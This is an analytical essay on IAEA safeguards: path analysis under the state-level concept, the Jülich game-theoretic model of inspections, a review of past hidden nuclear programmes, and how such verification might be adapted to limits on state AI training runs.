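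Russia was the most outspoken critic, and its delegation accused the IAEA's staff of making safeguards decisions "behind closed doors". In 2014 its ambassador, Grigory Berdennikov, objected that member states seemed expected to trust the staff's choice of information, and warned that the IAEA could become an intelligence body above states. Other governments worried that political considerations would influence the IAEA's conclusions.

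In Arms Control Law's *Supplementary Document to the IAEA DG's 2013 Report on the State Level* (2014), a blogger argued that the IAEA would discriminate between states, paying less attention to "good states" and concentrating on "suspect states". He thought subjective or political judgements could decide which states were suspect, and that once a state was considered suspect, the IAEA would assume bad intent and watch every conceivable path. He doubted that any of the five nuclear-weapon states would ever accept such treatment.

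The blogger was partly wrong about the method. The IAEA analyses paths for every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, including Canada and Iran, without asking whether the state wants a bomb. But the blogger was right that the broader conclusion can bring lighter inspections, and the IAEA's staff decide who receives it.

The state-level concept also drew a legal objection. Valery Bytchkov, who co-wrote the Russian-US paper, told Mayhew that the general principles in the first part of the 1972 template provide for verification of the whole state, while the procedures in the second part are built around individual facilities. In his view, this is why the IAEA needed the Additional Protocol. If he is right, the IAEA has few procedures for verifying the whole of a state that has not signed a protocol. Some governments feared that inspectors would use the state-level concept as a "back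 door" to the protocol's powers in those states.

The IAEA replied that the concept is no substitute for a protocol. The approach for each state uses only the measures available under that state's agreements, and the concept imposes no new obligations. The IAEA could also justify treating states differently by citing the 1972 template, under which it must consider a state's fuel cycle and the quality of its accounting when deciding how often to inspect. These are good answers to the claim that the IAEA was giving itself new rights, but they offer less guidance on how it should use the discretion it already had.

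### Six factors

To show that this discretion had limits, the IAEA published what it called an exhaustive list of the "State-specific factors" it takes into account:

1. the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn;
2. the state's nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities;
3. the technical capabilities of the state's own system for accounting for nuclear material;
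4. the IAEA's ability to use certain measures in the state, such as remote monitoring;
5. how the state cooperates with the IAEA;
6. the IAEA's experience of applying safeguards there.

The first, second and fourth caused relatively little trouble. Some states thought that judging the quality of national accounting systems would penalise developing countries. Others asked how anyone could measure cooperation objectively. The IAEA responded by pointing to things it can check, such as whether reports arrive on time, how quickly a state answers questions and whether it issues visas to inspectors. Mayhew finds this a reasonable way to measure cooperation.

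Cooley and Moran are more cautious. They looked for ways to measure the factors and concluded that the factors as a whole "cannot be meaningfully quantified", although the IAEA could develop indicators for some of their parts. They also say the IAEA should not use the factors to grade states. In their account, poor cooperation mainly means that the IAEA has to work harder to reach the same objectives, while the state's paths and the priority of each objective stay the same.

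This defence is weaker than it looks, because a judgement about a state's cooperation, one of the factors critics distrusted most, can still affect how closely inspectors look at a reactor. Cooley and Moran also write that a number of states with protocols lack the broader conclusion because the IAEA found shortcomings in their cooperation. The broader conclusion is part of the first factor, which the IAEA uses to set priorities, so a state that cooperates badly can end up with stricter priorities. That may be sensible, since the IAEA knows less about such a state.

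The IAEA won over many of its critics by talking to them. It held six technical meetings with member states in 2014 before producing that year's supplementary document, which even some of the more vocal opponents received well, according to Mayhew. Russia evidently still had doubts, since Berdennikov's complaint came a few weeks later.

### Does the new procedure make the results consistent?

Dividing effort by path makes consistency harder than it was with a checklist. Two groups might disagree about whether a state could build a reprocessing plant in one year or four, and that could move a path from the medium term to the near term. Bytchkov and Cooley worried about this, writing that the results depended on each group's judgement of what a state could do and how long it would take to develop what it lacked.

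The new procedure deals with much of the problem. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia, and from the European Commission helped the IAEA define a model undeclared facility, with standard times for processing a significant quantity of material. They also helped specify the industry, equipment and knowledge a state would need to build and run one. Each group now starts from the same list of requirements and no longer has to estimate for itself how fast a secret plant could work. Several levels of managers and a committee then review each approach before the head of safeguards approves it.

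The IAEA reports that the results are consistent, well documented and reproducible. This is its own assessment, and the Director General mentions no trial in which two groups analysed the same state independently. Groups also still have to judge what a state already has, often from incomplete information. Standard times add another risk, because an error in the model facility would affect every state's plan in the same direction. If a group working alone underestimated how quickly a state could reprocess fuel, only that state's plan would be wrong.

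The complaint about discrimination is harder to answer. The IAEA has used the new procedure only for states with the broader conclusion, its highest level of assurance. Governments that feared being listed as suspects are more likely to be among the states without that conclusion, and the IAEA has not yet applied the procedure to those states. Until it does, they have only its promise that it will treat them as consistently as the others.

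## Paths as a graph and inspection as a game

Two groups of analysts can rank the same country's paths differently, and standard times and management reviews only reduce that risk. Researchers at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a public research centre in Germany, proposed doing most of the ranking by calculation. They called their aim "differentiation without discrimination", meaning that states would still get different inspections, but only because analysts had entered different facts into the same procedure.

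In *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, Listner, Canty and colleagues describe a three-stage method. Analysts draw the state's options as a network, a computer finds every path through it, and a calculation from game theory weighs what the state could gain on each path against the risk of detection. The method is a research proposal that has interested the IAEA, but there is no public evidence that the agency plans inspections this way.

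### The state's options as a network

*Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Allen, Dreicer and colleagues, 2015) explains the Jülich network by comparing it to the map in a route planner, which stores places, the streets between them and the length of each street. Each place, or node, is a form of material, such as natural uranium or spent fuel. Each street, or edge, is a process that turns one form into another. The map starts at a node named "Origin" and ends at weapons-usable material.

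Two nodes can have several edges between them, because a state can often take the same step by diversion, misuse, secret production or undeclared import. For example, irradiating uranium in a declared reactor is one edge and irradiating it in a secret reactor is another. Analysts start from a general network based on the Physical Model and remove what does not apply. If a state has no enrichment plant, they delete the edges for misusing one but always keep the edges for secret enrichment.

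Experts then grade each edge on technical difficulty, time and cost, from 0 (very attractive to the state) to 3 (very unattractive). The edge's weight is the average of the three grades. The criteria come from the Generation IV International Forum, a group of countries that develops new reactor designs and assesses how easily a state could misuse them. The experts ignore inspectors at this stage because detection enters the calculation later.

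Here are some invented grades for a state with a store of uranium, a research reactor and some spent fuel:

| Step | Difficulty | Time | Cost | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert spent fuel | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Divert uranium | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Make targets in a secret workshop | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Irradiate the targets in the declared reactor | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Reprocess in a secret laboratory | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 |

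The length of a path is the sum of its weights. On path A, the state diverts spent fuel and reprocesses it, for a length of 2. On path B, it diverts uranium, makes targets, irradiates them and reprocesses them, for a length of 4. Length here measures unattractiveness and has no unit, whereas the IAEA measures path length in years.

A real network has far more paths, so a computer finds them with a depth-first search. The search follows one chain of edges to the end, then goes back to the last fork and takes the next branch, until it has tried every branch. The result is a complete list of paths ranked by attractiveness.

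### What the state stands to gain or lose

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions in which each side's best choice depends on what the other side does. In the Jülich game, the state either complies or takes one of its paths, and the IAEA chooses which combination of technical objectives to pursue.

For the state, complying without any trouble is worth 0. A false alarm costs it a little (f), and getting caught costs it more (b). Success on a path is worth d, which depends on how long that path is compared with the shortest one:

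d = length of the shortest path ÷ length of this path

Path A is the shortest, so its d is 1. Path B is twice as long, so its d is 0.5. For the IAEA, the outcomes from worst to best are a missed violation, a detected violation, a false alarm, and compliance with no alarm.

The non-detection probability, β, is the chance that the IAEA misses a violation if the state carries one out. For a path with several steps, the model multiplies the values of β for the steps, which assumes that the checks fail independently. The state can then expect to gain, on average:

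d × β − b × (1 − β)

According to *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001), inspections deter a violation if the state expects less from it than from complying. If there are no false alarms, complying is worth 0, so a path is deterred when its expected value is below 0. This happens when the probability of detection is higher than d ÷ (d + b).

Suppose b is 1, so that getting caught is as bad for the state as success on its best path is good. Deterring the state then requires a detection probability above 50% on path A and above 33% on path B. If the IAEA has a 40% chance of detecting path A, the state's expected payoff from trying it is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it has a reason to try. At 60%, the expected payoff is −0.2, and the state does better by complying.

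False alarms raise these thresholds because they make compliance less rewarding. If a compliant state faces a 10% chance of a false alarm that lowers its payoff by 0.5, its expected payoff from complying is −0.05, and path A needs a detection probability above 52.5%.

### Why the shortest path is not enough

Path A is more attractive than path B, so the IAEA might be inclined to concentrate on it. Suppose that inspectors have no chance of finding the secret laboratory or the target workshop and must rely on checks at declared sites. Their budget gives them 60 percentage points of detection probability, which they can divide freely between the spent fuel on path A and the uranium and reactor on path B.

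If inspectors spend all 60 points on path A, they deter the state from taking it. But path B is then free of risk and worth 0.5, so the state takes that instead. Listner and colleagues therefore keep every plausible path in the calculation, because a path that looks technically poor can become the state's best option once inspectors cover the others.

Inspectors with 60 points do best by putting 40 on path A and 20 on path B. The state can then expect 0.2 on either path and gains nothing by switching. If inspectors moved points to one path, the other would become more rewarding. Their plan is stable only if the state chooses unpredictably, taking each path half the time. If the state always took path A, inspectors would move all their points there. The two plans form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own plan alone.

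Real checks do not divide neatly into points. The Jülich software instead looks for the equilibrium among whole combinations of technical objectives, and in that equilibrium the IAEA can end up choosing between combinations at random, with set probabilities. Inspectors already make random short-notice visits, and the model extends that randomness to the choice of what to look for.

At the equilibrium, a state that learned of the 40–20 split would gain nothing from it, because path B has less coverage but is also worth less. A plan that left path B uncovered would work only if it stayed secret. In practice, the IAEA cannot be sure that it values a state's paths as the state does, so it still has good reason to keep its coverage goals secret.

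Listner and colleagues turn the equilibrium into an effectiveness score. If the IAEA's payoff from a missed violation is −1, effectiveness is 100% plus its expected payoff, which is zero or negative. Suppose its payoff from a detected violation is −0.5. With 60 points, it detects the state 30% of the time on average, so its expected payoff is −0.85 and its effectiveness is 15%. With 90 points, it could put 55 on path A and 35 on path B, the state would comply, and effectiveness would be 100%.

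Between these two, the score jumps from about 21% at 83 points to 100% at 84, because the IAEA needs just over 83 points to deter the state from both paths. Analysts can repeat the calculation for different budgets to find the plan that reaches a given score with the smallest budget, but near a threshold a tiny error in the inputs can make a failing plan score 100%.

The formula for d always gives a state's shortest path a value of 1, even if that path is very hard. If b is the same for both, a state with no nuclear industry and a state with a reprocessing plant would therefore both need a detection probability above 50% on their best path. The IAEA's own procedure, by contrast, sets a higher coverage goal for a path that takes one year than for one that takes six.

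### Interest from the IAEA, but no sign of adoption

The Jülich group developed the method at the request of the IAEA's Member State Support Programme (Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues, 2016, *ACQUISITION PATH ANALYSIS MODELING USING THE JOINT COMPREHENSIVE PLAN OF ACTION*). Governments fund research for the IAEA through this programme, and the German government paid for Listner and colleagues' paper. The IAEA included the paper in its October 2014 safeguards symposium, in a session that Gotthard Stein chaired with Arpad Vincze.

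Most of the tests used invented states. Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues (2015), in *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept*, described a hypothetical state in an Excel spreadsheet and used a Python program to find and rank its paths. Stein and colleagues then tried the model on Iran, using the terms of the 2015 nuclear deal and public information about it. They judged the model useful and listed possible improvements. Listner, Niemeyer and colleagues (2016), in *A strategic model for state compliance verification*, present the same approach for assessing arms control treaties in general.

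The software was still at an early stage in 2018. *Developing a Tool for Acquisition Path Analysis and Strategy (TAPAS)* (Listner, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2018) described a prototype and a "first working draft" of an improved version. The draft could manage data, model a state's network, and calculate and display its paths. The plan also included the game, but the paper did not list it among the draft's functions.

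Other tools share some of these ideas. Miller and colleagues at Los Alamos also represent the fuel cycle as a directed graph, a network whose edges run one way, and rank the paths through it. But the guide that Nakao and colleagues described in 2014 ends with an estimate of how long each path would take and does not include a game. Vincze later became the lead author of the paper on Pathfinder, so the IAEA certainly knew of the Jülich work. But the paper describes a tool that applies standard coverage goals and performance targets, and it does not mention payoffs or equilibria.

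### Four ways to estimate the chance of finding a secret plant

The Jülich method needs a value of β for every step. Inspectors can calculate β at declared sites from their sampling plans, but in 2014 there was no model for calculating it for secret plants and undeclared imports. A secret plant could be anywhere in the country, evidence of an import could be anywhere in the world, and analysts may not know in advance which clue will reveal either. In 2018 the IAEA still listed the ability "to determine detection probabilities" among its top priorities.

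In the example, both paths end in the secret laboratory, which inspectors so far had no chance of finding. If they keep their 40–20 split, they need about a 17% chance of finding it to deter the state from both paths. The state's chance of escaping would then fall from 60% to 50% on path A and from 80% to 67% on path B, which are the two thresholds. Listner and colleagues suggest four ways to estimate a figure like this.

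The simplest way to estimate the chance of detecting a secret facility is by analogy. If the IAEA uses all its measures at a declared facility, it can reach a 90% chance of detection. Analysts could assume the same 90% for secret facilities when the IAEA uses every measure it has for finding them, such as searches of open sources. If it used only half of those measures, the chance would be half as high, or 45%, which would be ample in the example. But the comparison between inspecting declared facilities and searching for secret ones rests only on this assumption, which Listner and colleagues admit is practically impossible to validate.

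Another way is to use Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability in light of new evidence. Suppose a certain kind of purchase turns up in 80% of countries that have a secret reprocessing plant and 5% of countries that do not. If analysts thought beforehand that a state had a 1% chance of having a plant, the purchase would raise the probability to about 14%. If they thought 10%, it would rise to 64%. If the IAEA raises an alarm only above 50%, it would never raise one on this evidence when starting from 1%, so β would be 100%. Starting from 10%, β would be 20%.

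This approach makes analysts spell out their reasoning from clues to conclusions. Listner and colleagues would take the likelihood of each clue from the Physical Model, but analysts would first have to convert its ratings of strong, medium and weak into percentages. The starting probability is a bigger problem because it is partly a guess about whether the state wants a bomb, and the IAEA avoids judging that. The IAEA could use the same starting probability for every state, but Listner and colleagues concede that this "hardly reflects reality".

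Analysts could also estimate β from past cases by dividing the number of violations the IAEA missed by the total number of violations. This is easy and needs no theory, but there have been few violations. If the IAEA had detected four out of five, the estimate would be 20%, and the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 72%. The estimate would also leave out any missed violations that never came to light. If there were two of these, the true figure would be three in seven, or 43%.

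The last proposal divides the IAEA's analysis of information into the five stages of the "intelligence cycle", namely planning, collecting, processing, analysing and passing on the results. Analysts estimate the chance of an error at each stage and combine the estimates into β. If each stage has a 10% chance of losing the vital clue, β is 41%. If each has a 30% chance, β is 83%, and the chance of detection is about the 17% that the example needs. The calculation could show the IAEA which stage to improve. However, analysts have to estimate five error rates instead of one, and the formula treats the errors as independent, although a badly planned search will probably also collect the wrong things.

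The Livermore researchers' exposure scores avoid the problem, but analysts could not put them into the Jülich game, which multiplies probabilities.

### False precision

Even if the arithmetic is right, one could object that its inputs are guesses, so an answer like 17% suggests more confidence than anyone has. Cooley and Moran came to a similar view about putting numbers on the State-specific factors. Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) reviewed the methods proposed for path analysis and called replacing human judgement with algorithms "a contentious issue" that needed an evidence-based assessment.

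The Jülich group accepts part of this. In their 2015 article in the Journal of Nuclear Materials Management, they call setting the parameters "a non-trivial task". Listner and colleagues say that the parameters influence the results in very complex ways, and they leave testing this influence to future work.

If the experts had graded secret reprocessing one point worse on difficulty, time and cost, path A would have a length of 3 and path B a length of 5. The threshold for path B would rise from 33% to 38%, a modest change for a large disagreement among experts.

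The grades have other weaknesses that such a test does not catch. Because the model averages them, a step that is quick and cheap but almost too difficult for the state's engineers (3, 0, 0) has the same weight as one that is slightly difficult, slow and expensive (1, 1, 1). The time grade also assumes that faster is better. Allen and colleagues report that experts at an exercise on a warhead treaty thought a slow path could appeal to a state if it was very stealthy.

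The value of b matters much more. If the state loses only 0.5 by getting caught, the inspectors need a 40% chance of finding the laboratory, even after dividing their 60 points in the best way. If it loses 2, they can deter it from both paths without ever finding the laboratory. No one can measure b, which depends on things like how much a government fears sanctions and how long it expects to stay in power. Analysts could use the same b for every state, which would be fair, but the model's conclusion about whether inspections are sufficient would then depend on a convention. Listner and colleagues describe reaching that conclusion as the purpose of acquisition path analysis.

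Their reply to the objection is that the IAEA has to divide its budget between declared sites and the search for undeclared ones, whether or not it has numbers for both. If it can calculate the benefit of inspecting a reactor but describes the benefit of searching only in words, it will struggle to justify spending on searches. A manager who moves money from reactor inspections to satellite images has already assumed something about how well the images reveal undeclared sites.

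The example supports this reply better than it supports the verdict on sufficiency. Suppose the IAEA gives up 10 of its 60 points at declared sites so that it can search for the laboratory. The state then has less to gain if the search raises the chance of finding the laboratory from zero to more than about 7%. This threshold doesn't depend on b or on how the experts grade the steps, only on how much detection the inspectors give up and what they get in return. Analysts can use what they know about the state to argue about whether a search would achieve 7%, without agreeing on an exact value for β.

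An exact value could do harm if the IAEA derived it with the wrong method. An estimate by analogy with declared facilities would give half of the available search measures a 45% chance of finding the laboratory, which would make the search look like a very good use of inspectors. The IAEA might then move inspectors away from reactors based on a number that nobody can check.

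## How reliable path analysis has been

Nobody outside the IAEA can compare its lists of paths with what states later did, because the lists are secret. Most known cases of cheating also predate the current form of the method. The nearest substitute is to take programmes that states hid and ask whether an analyst at the time would have listed the paths they used. This makes the method look a little more reliable than it is, because a path is easier to think of once somebody has taken it.

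### How hidden programmes came to light

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, but during the 1980s it secretly tried to enrich uranium. Its main method was electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to sort atoms by mass. The United States had used the same method in the Manhattan Project. Grape, Branger and colleagues (2025), in *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons*, note that export controls slowed Iraq but did not close this path, because simple, old equipment was good enough.

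An IAEA analyst in the 1980s would have missed Iraq's secret enrichment, because the agency's analysis started from declared material at declared sites and Iraq's secret work needed neither. Even an analyst who looked at the whole country might have dismissed electromagnetic separation, which the United States had given up as wasteful soon after the Second World War.

In 1990 the Iraqi leadership also ordered engineers to divert highly enriched fuel from its safeguarded research reactors. Any analyst would have ranked that path near the top, but the Gulf War interrupted the work before Iraq had extracted the uranium. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors broad rights to search, and they uncovered the enrichment programme with help from a defector and intelligence agencies. Trevor Findlay's case study, introduced in APLN's *The IAEA, Iraq, and the Future of Non-Proliferation*,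 examines the IAEA's organisational culture as a partial explanation for the earlier failure.

The IAEA detected North Korea's violation through its own measurements. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single campaign. Inspectors took samples at its Yongbyon reprocessing plant and tested them for americium. Freshly separated plutonium contains none, but its isotope plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. About 5% of the plutonium-241 has decayed after one year and 14% after three, so the ratio of the two isotopes shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to several campaigns over several years.

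North Korea had a suitable reactor and a reprocessing plant at the same site, so any analyst would have ranked this path highly. But detection did not stop North Korea. When the IAEA asked in 1993 to inspect two suspected waste sites that American satellites had photographed, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It withdrew for good in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, Findlay examined cases including North Korea, Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria, and found that none of the cases followed the procedure in the IAEA's rules for states in breach.

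An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Iran was building it to hold up to 50,000 centrifuges, with technology from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold centrifuge designs and parts. Iran argued that it did not yet have to declare the plant, because the version of the rules it had accepted let a state wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Environmental samples became important only after inspectors knew where to go. In 2003 they found particles of highly enriched uranium at Natanz and at a workshop in Tehran, and Iran admitted it had tested centrifuges with undeclared uranium.

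An analyst in 2002 would have listed a secret centrifuge plant as a possible path for Iran, because secret enrichment is a standard entry in path analysis. But the analyst might not have ranked it highly, since Iran had no known enrichment industry.

The possibility of a secret enrichment plant was obvious by the time of Fordow, Iran's second, which is inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009, days before American, British and French leaders announced that their intelligence agencies already knew. The plant started operating in 2011, and the United States bombed it in June 2025.

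Libya bought most of what it needed for its nuclear weapons programme. Khan's network supplied centrifuges, uranium hexafluoride and drawings of a bomb. In October 2003, American and British intelligence led to the seizure of a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya had already opened talks with the two governments, and it renounced the programme in December. An analyst would have listed both secret enrichment and undeclared imports as possible routes, but would probably have ranked them near the bottom because Libya had so little industry. That ranking would have been a fairly accurate forecast, because Libya never got an enrichment plant working.

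Syria secretly built a reactor, with North Korean help according to American intelligence. Israel bombed the building in September 2007, and seven months later the United States told the IAEA that it had been a reactor. Inspectors found particles of processed uranium at the site in 2008, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor. Syria's only declared reactor was far too small to make a useful amount of plutonium, and an analyst judging Syrian skills alone would have expected a larger one to take a very long time. Syria would also have needed a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium, and nobody has publicly identified one.

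In *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, Roberts considers the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity. The IAEA's timeliness goals apply only to declared material. It appears to have met them in all four cases, but it detected the violation only in North Korea.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria all restricted inspectors' work or refused them access without a reasonable justification. Path analysis does not use this warning sign. Treating obstruction as a warning sign is slightly circular, because obstructing inspectors is itself a breach of safeguards. Still, inspectors can observe a refusal, whereas they have to estimate what a state is able to build.

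### How long a path takes

The IAEA now sets coverage goals partly by how long each path would take. If analysts estimate six years for a path that would really take 18 months, inspectors may give it too little attention.

Kim and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, reviewed estimates of completion time and concluded that they "can be fraught with uncertainty and subject to bias", which could make safeguards both less effective and less efficient. *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis* (Renda et al., 2014), which the same researchers wrote with three others, had already presented some of the evidence. It cites a study that applied engineering project management to known weapons programmes. The study's predictions of when a state would get its first nuclear device tended to be wrong, because motives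 and institutions often mattered more than engineering.

During the Manhattan Project, for example, work that would have taken nearly two decades in peacetime took less than half as long because the builders did each step faster and did several at once. Scientists had only begun to understand the physics at the time.

Analysts can greatly underestimate a state's capabilities, which is the error that matters most to inspectors. Renda and colleagues cite a study of American intelligence suggesting that agencies have underestimated foreign nuclear capabilities by around five years. At the time, the IAEA counted a path as plausible only if the state could complete it within five years. A capability that analysts ruled out as too distant might therefore already exist.

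The size of the likely error depends on the kind of step. Analysts can estimate how quickly a state could divert spent fuel by starting from a known number of fuel assemblies in a known pond. Estimates for misuse of a declared plant depend more on judgement, but the building and its equipment still limit what the state can do. For a secret plant, the state can choose the site, size, number of workers and process, and it can buy parts abroad. Some published studies describe every method of enrichment as needing sophisticated technology in large and expensive facilities, while others describe a small centrifuge plant as within reach of a country with little industry.

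The state may also mislead analysts who rely on open sources. Renda and colleagues list ways to do this, such as controlling what scientists publish, spreading purchases over several suppliers and putting a plant inside another secure site. They add that evidence can, in principle, show that a state already has a plant. Whether it could build one in time is always partly a matter of judgement.

Intelligence estimates have erred in both directions. As the Second World War ended, American intelligence agencies thought the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb was 1953, as War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* recounts. Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, predicted it would take 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviet Union would never build one. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

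In July 1965 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reported that India could test a nuclear device within 12 to 18 months of deciding to. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, which compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, judges this an overstatement. Indian scientists formally restarted work on nuclear devices in 1972 and tested one in May 1974, in what India called a peaceful nuclear explosion. In 1969 the committee had also promised policymakers six months' warning of an atmospheric test and longer for a full-scale underground one, but made an exception for a simple demonstration, which India could prepare at short notice. Britain gave no such warning before the 1974 test.

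The same article finds that the three countries' agencies did not habitually exaggerate, except where they expected an arms race, and that knowing more about a government's intentions did not by itself make them more accurate. *Misunderestimation* (2006) likewise describes an American record of overestimating some programmes and underestimating others. Because the errors run in both directions, the IAEA can't correct for them by always adding or always subtracting a few years.

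Intelligence agencies were trying to predict what governments would do, while the IAEA estimates only how fast a state could acquire material for a nuclear weapon if it tried. It also has inspectors inside declared nuclear plants. Its estimates may therefore be more accurate than the agencies', but it has not published a comparison of them with what happened.

Renda, Kim and Cojazzi (2015) proposed a sounder basis for the test of plausibility and a more formal treatment of the difficulty of each step. They also wanted analysts to assess the uncertainty in their information and to have guidance on factors affecting speed that the IAEA's list leaves out. The IAEA's newer procedure partly addresses these proposals with its standard processing times and its category for long-term paths.

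But a standard time may not fit a government in a hurry, which can hire more people and build several plants at once. Its urgency depends on its motives, which the IAEA refuses to judge. If analysts assumed that every state would go as fast as its industry allowed, they would bring back some of the worst-case planning that path analysis was supposed to replace.

### Why states chose uranium or plutonium

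If states chose paths for technical reasons, ranking paths by difficulty, time and cost should predict their choices. In 1994 Joel Ullom briefly examined why 13 states had pursued uranium, plutonium or both. Grape and colleagues studied the same question in ten states 30 years later. Ullom could not have considered Khan's sales to Iran, Libya and North Korea, which investigators exposed between the two studies.

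Six of the ten states began with plutonium: Sweden, Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Iraq. The United States, the Soviet Union and Iran explored both plutonium and uranium, and South Africa chose uranium. Pakistan, North Korea, Iraq and Iran later shifted their main effort to uranium, although Pakistan eventually returned to plutonium as well.

Technical reasons explain part of this. Sweden thought enrichment too difficult and expensive. Foreign suppliers were willing to sell research reactors that ran on natural uranium, partly because buyers would not need enrichment. For a state without centrifuges, plutonium was often the easier choice.

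But other technical factors had little effect. Grape and colleagues found only one case in which uranium resources affected the choice, and none in which a state chose its material solely because of its aircraft or missiles. Whether the programme was open or secret also made little difference. Foreign relations, including illegal ones, mattered much more. Khan's stolen designs drew Pakistan towards uranium, and his network later did the same with Iran and North Korea. Iraq changed course after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981 and it could not get a replacement.

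Under the Jülich scoring method, a supplier can quickly change the ranking of paths. Suppose a state's plutonium path has a length of 2.5. Its uranium path consists only of secret enrichment, which experts give the worst grade of 3 for difficulty, time and cost, so its length is 3. Then a foreign network offers designs and parts, and the grades drop to 1, 2 and 1. This shortens the uranium path to 1.33 and makes it by far the more attractive, although nothing has changed at any declared site. Analysts who didn't know about the offer would still rank plutonium first.

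Khan mostly sold equipment and know-how. Acquiring these is not a step in the IAEA's analysis, where "undeclared import" means importing nuclear material. Analysts have to allow for such help when they judge whether a state could build a secret plant. Grape and colleagues recommend using export-control information to track specialised materials and equipment, because centrifuge plants are hard to detect from a distance.

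Their study also found that Sweden, North Korea, Iraq and Iran used civil nuclear programmes as cover, but none of them took plutonium from a civilian power reactor. Governments may have avoided power reactors because small reactors are better for making weapons plutonium, or because inspectors were watching the power reactors, in which case safeguards worked. Ten cases, each with its own circumstances, are too few to decide between these explanations.

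### Unlisted, underrated or unwatched

Path analysis can fail because a path is missing from the list, because analysts rank it too low, or because the IAEA has no measure that works against it. The table was reconstructed with hindsight and shows how well a careful analyst of the time might have done.

| Programme | On the list? | Ranked high enough? | Working measure? | First exposed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
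| Iraq, secret enrichment | No | No | No | Inspections after the war |
| North Korea, plutonium | Yes | Yes | Yes | IAEA samples |
| Iran, Natanz | Yes | Doubtful | No | Opposition group |
| Libya, enrichment | Yes | Probably not | No | Intelligence on suppliers |
| Syria, reactor | Probably | Probably not | No | Foreign intelligence |
| Iran, Fordow | Yes | Yes | No | Foreign intelligence |

The most common failure was the lack of a working measure, which affected five of the six programmes. Only Iraq's path was missing from the list, and the IAEA has since dealt with the cause by looking for undeclared activities across the whole country.

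Failures caused by ranking a path low are harder to count, because they overlap with failures caused by having no measure to detect it. If analysts think a path is unlikely to be within a state's reach, nobody will put much effort into searching for it. Fordow helps separate the two causes. After Natanz, every analyst would have ranked secret enrichment in Iran highly, yet it still took foreign intelligence to expose the plant. A better ranking might have led the IAEA to look harder at Libya or Syria, but the agency would have had few tools for the search.

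None of these countries had an Additional Protocol in force while it was hiding its work, although Iran applied one voluntarily from late 2003 until early 2006. The table is therefore weak evidence of how well the IAEA does with its full set of tools. South Korea is a smaller but more encouraging case. In 2004, months after its protocol came into force, it disclosed that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers four years earlier.

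This record also doesn't justify moving most IAEA inspectors from declared sites to the search for secret ones. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* (2005), Lyman wrote that Iraq, North Korea and Iran had drawn attention to the IAEA's weakness in finding undeclared facilities, but he insisted that material accounting was still relevant. States may have built secret plants partly because accounting made diversion from declared ones too risky. If inspectors visited declared plants less often, diversion might become the easier choice.

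The record of past cases leaves out programmes that nobody detected. South Africa's was nearly missing. It built six bombs while outside the treaty, dismantled them, joined in 1991 and only announced in 1993 that it had had them. The record also leaves out governments that considered cheating but decided that inspectors would catch them. Omitting undetected programmes makes safeguards look better than they are, and omitting deterred governments makes them look worse, so an estimate of non-detection from past cases could be wrong in either direction. Grape and colleagues observe that none of their ten states avoided suspicion, but a state that had avoided it could not have been in their study.

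## What would have to be redefined for AI training

The IAEA developed path analysis for violations in which a state without nuclear weapons gets the material for one. In November 2014, safeguards specialists meeting at the European Commission's research centre in Ispra, Italy, tried the method on a different violation, in which a state that already has nuclear weapons cheats on a treaty limiting them. This is the closest precedent for AI, because the states most able to hide a large training run already conduct such runs lawfully.

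### The exercise at Ispra

Allen and colleagues describe a scenario in which two invented states sign a treaty that caps each side's total warheads and lets each deploy no more than 500. Both keep a complete weapons industry, from making the material to mounting warheads on delivery systems such as bombers.

On one cheating path, the state loads warheads from its declared reserve onto declared reserve aeroplanes, so the number deployed rises from 500 to 660. Inspectors know about every warhead and aeroplane, and the treaty allows the state to have them all, so the state breaks the treaty only by loading the warheads onto the aeroplanes.

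The network of nodes and edges was easy to adapt to warheads. A node becomes a warhead's status, such as "in reserve" or "deployed", and an edge becomes a step that changes it. The attractiveness grades were less useful because difficulty and cost hardly differ between paths. The state already knows how to take every step and may have paid for most of them. A country with large AI companies would likewise get a low difficulty grade on almost every route to covert training.

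The participants also had no agreed number of extra warheads that inspectors should try to detect. A few warheads above 500 would hardly threaten the other state, but even one might be a sign of much more cheating. Allen and colleagues therefore suggest considering two quantities, one that inspectors try to detect and a larger one that would change the strategic balance. Both might have to shrink if the states later reduced their arsenals.

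Permitted work can also hide cheating, because activities that would be alarming in most countries are routine in a state with nuclear weapons. Such a state could load its reserve warheads very quickly, and inspectors would have to notice just as quickly. An AI agreement would have all of these problems, and the first is deciding what inspectors should try to detect.

### Where a route ends

A nuclear path ends when the state has a significant quantity of metal. An AI agreement could define the end of a route as a training run above a compute limit, the training of a model with certain abilities, or possession of such a model, however the state got it.

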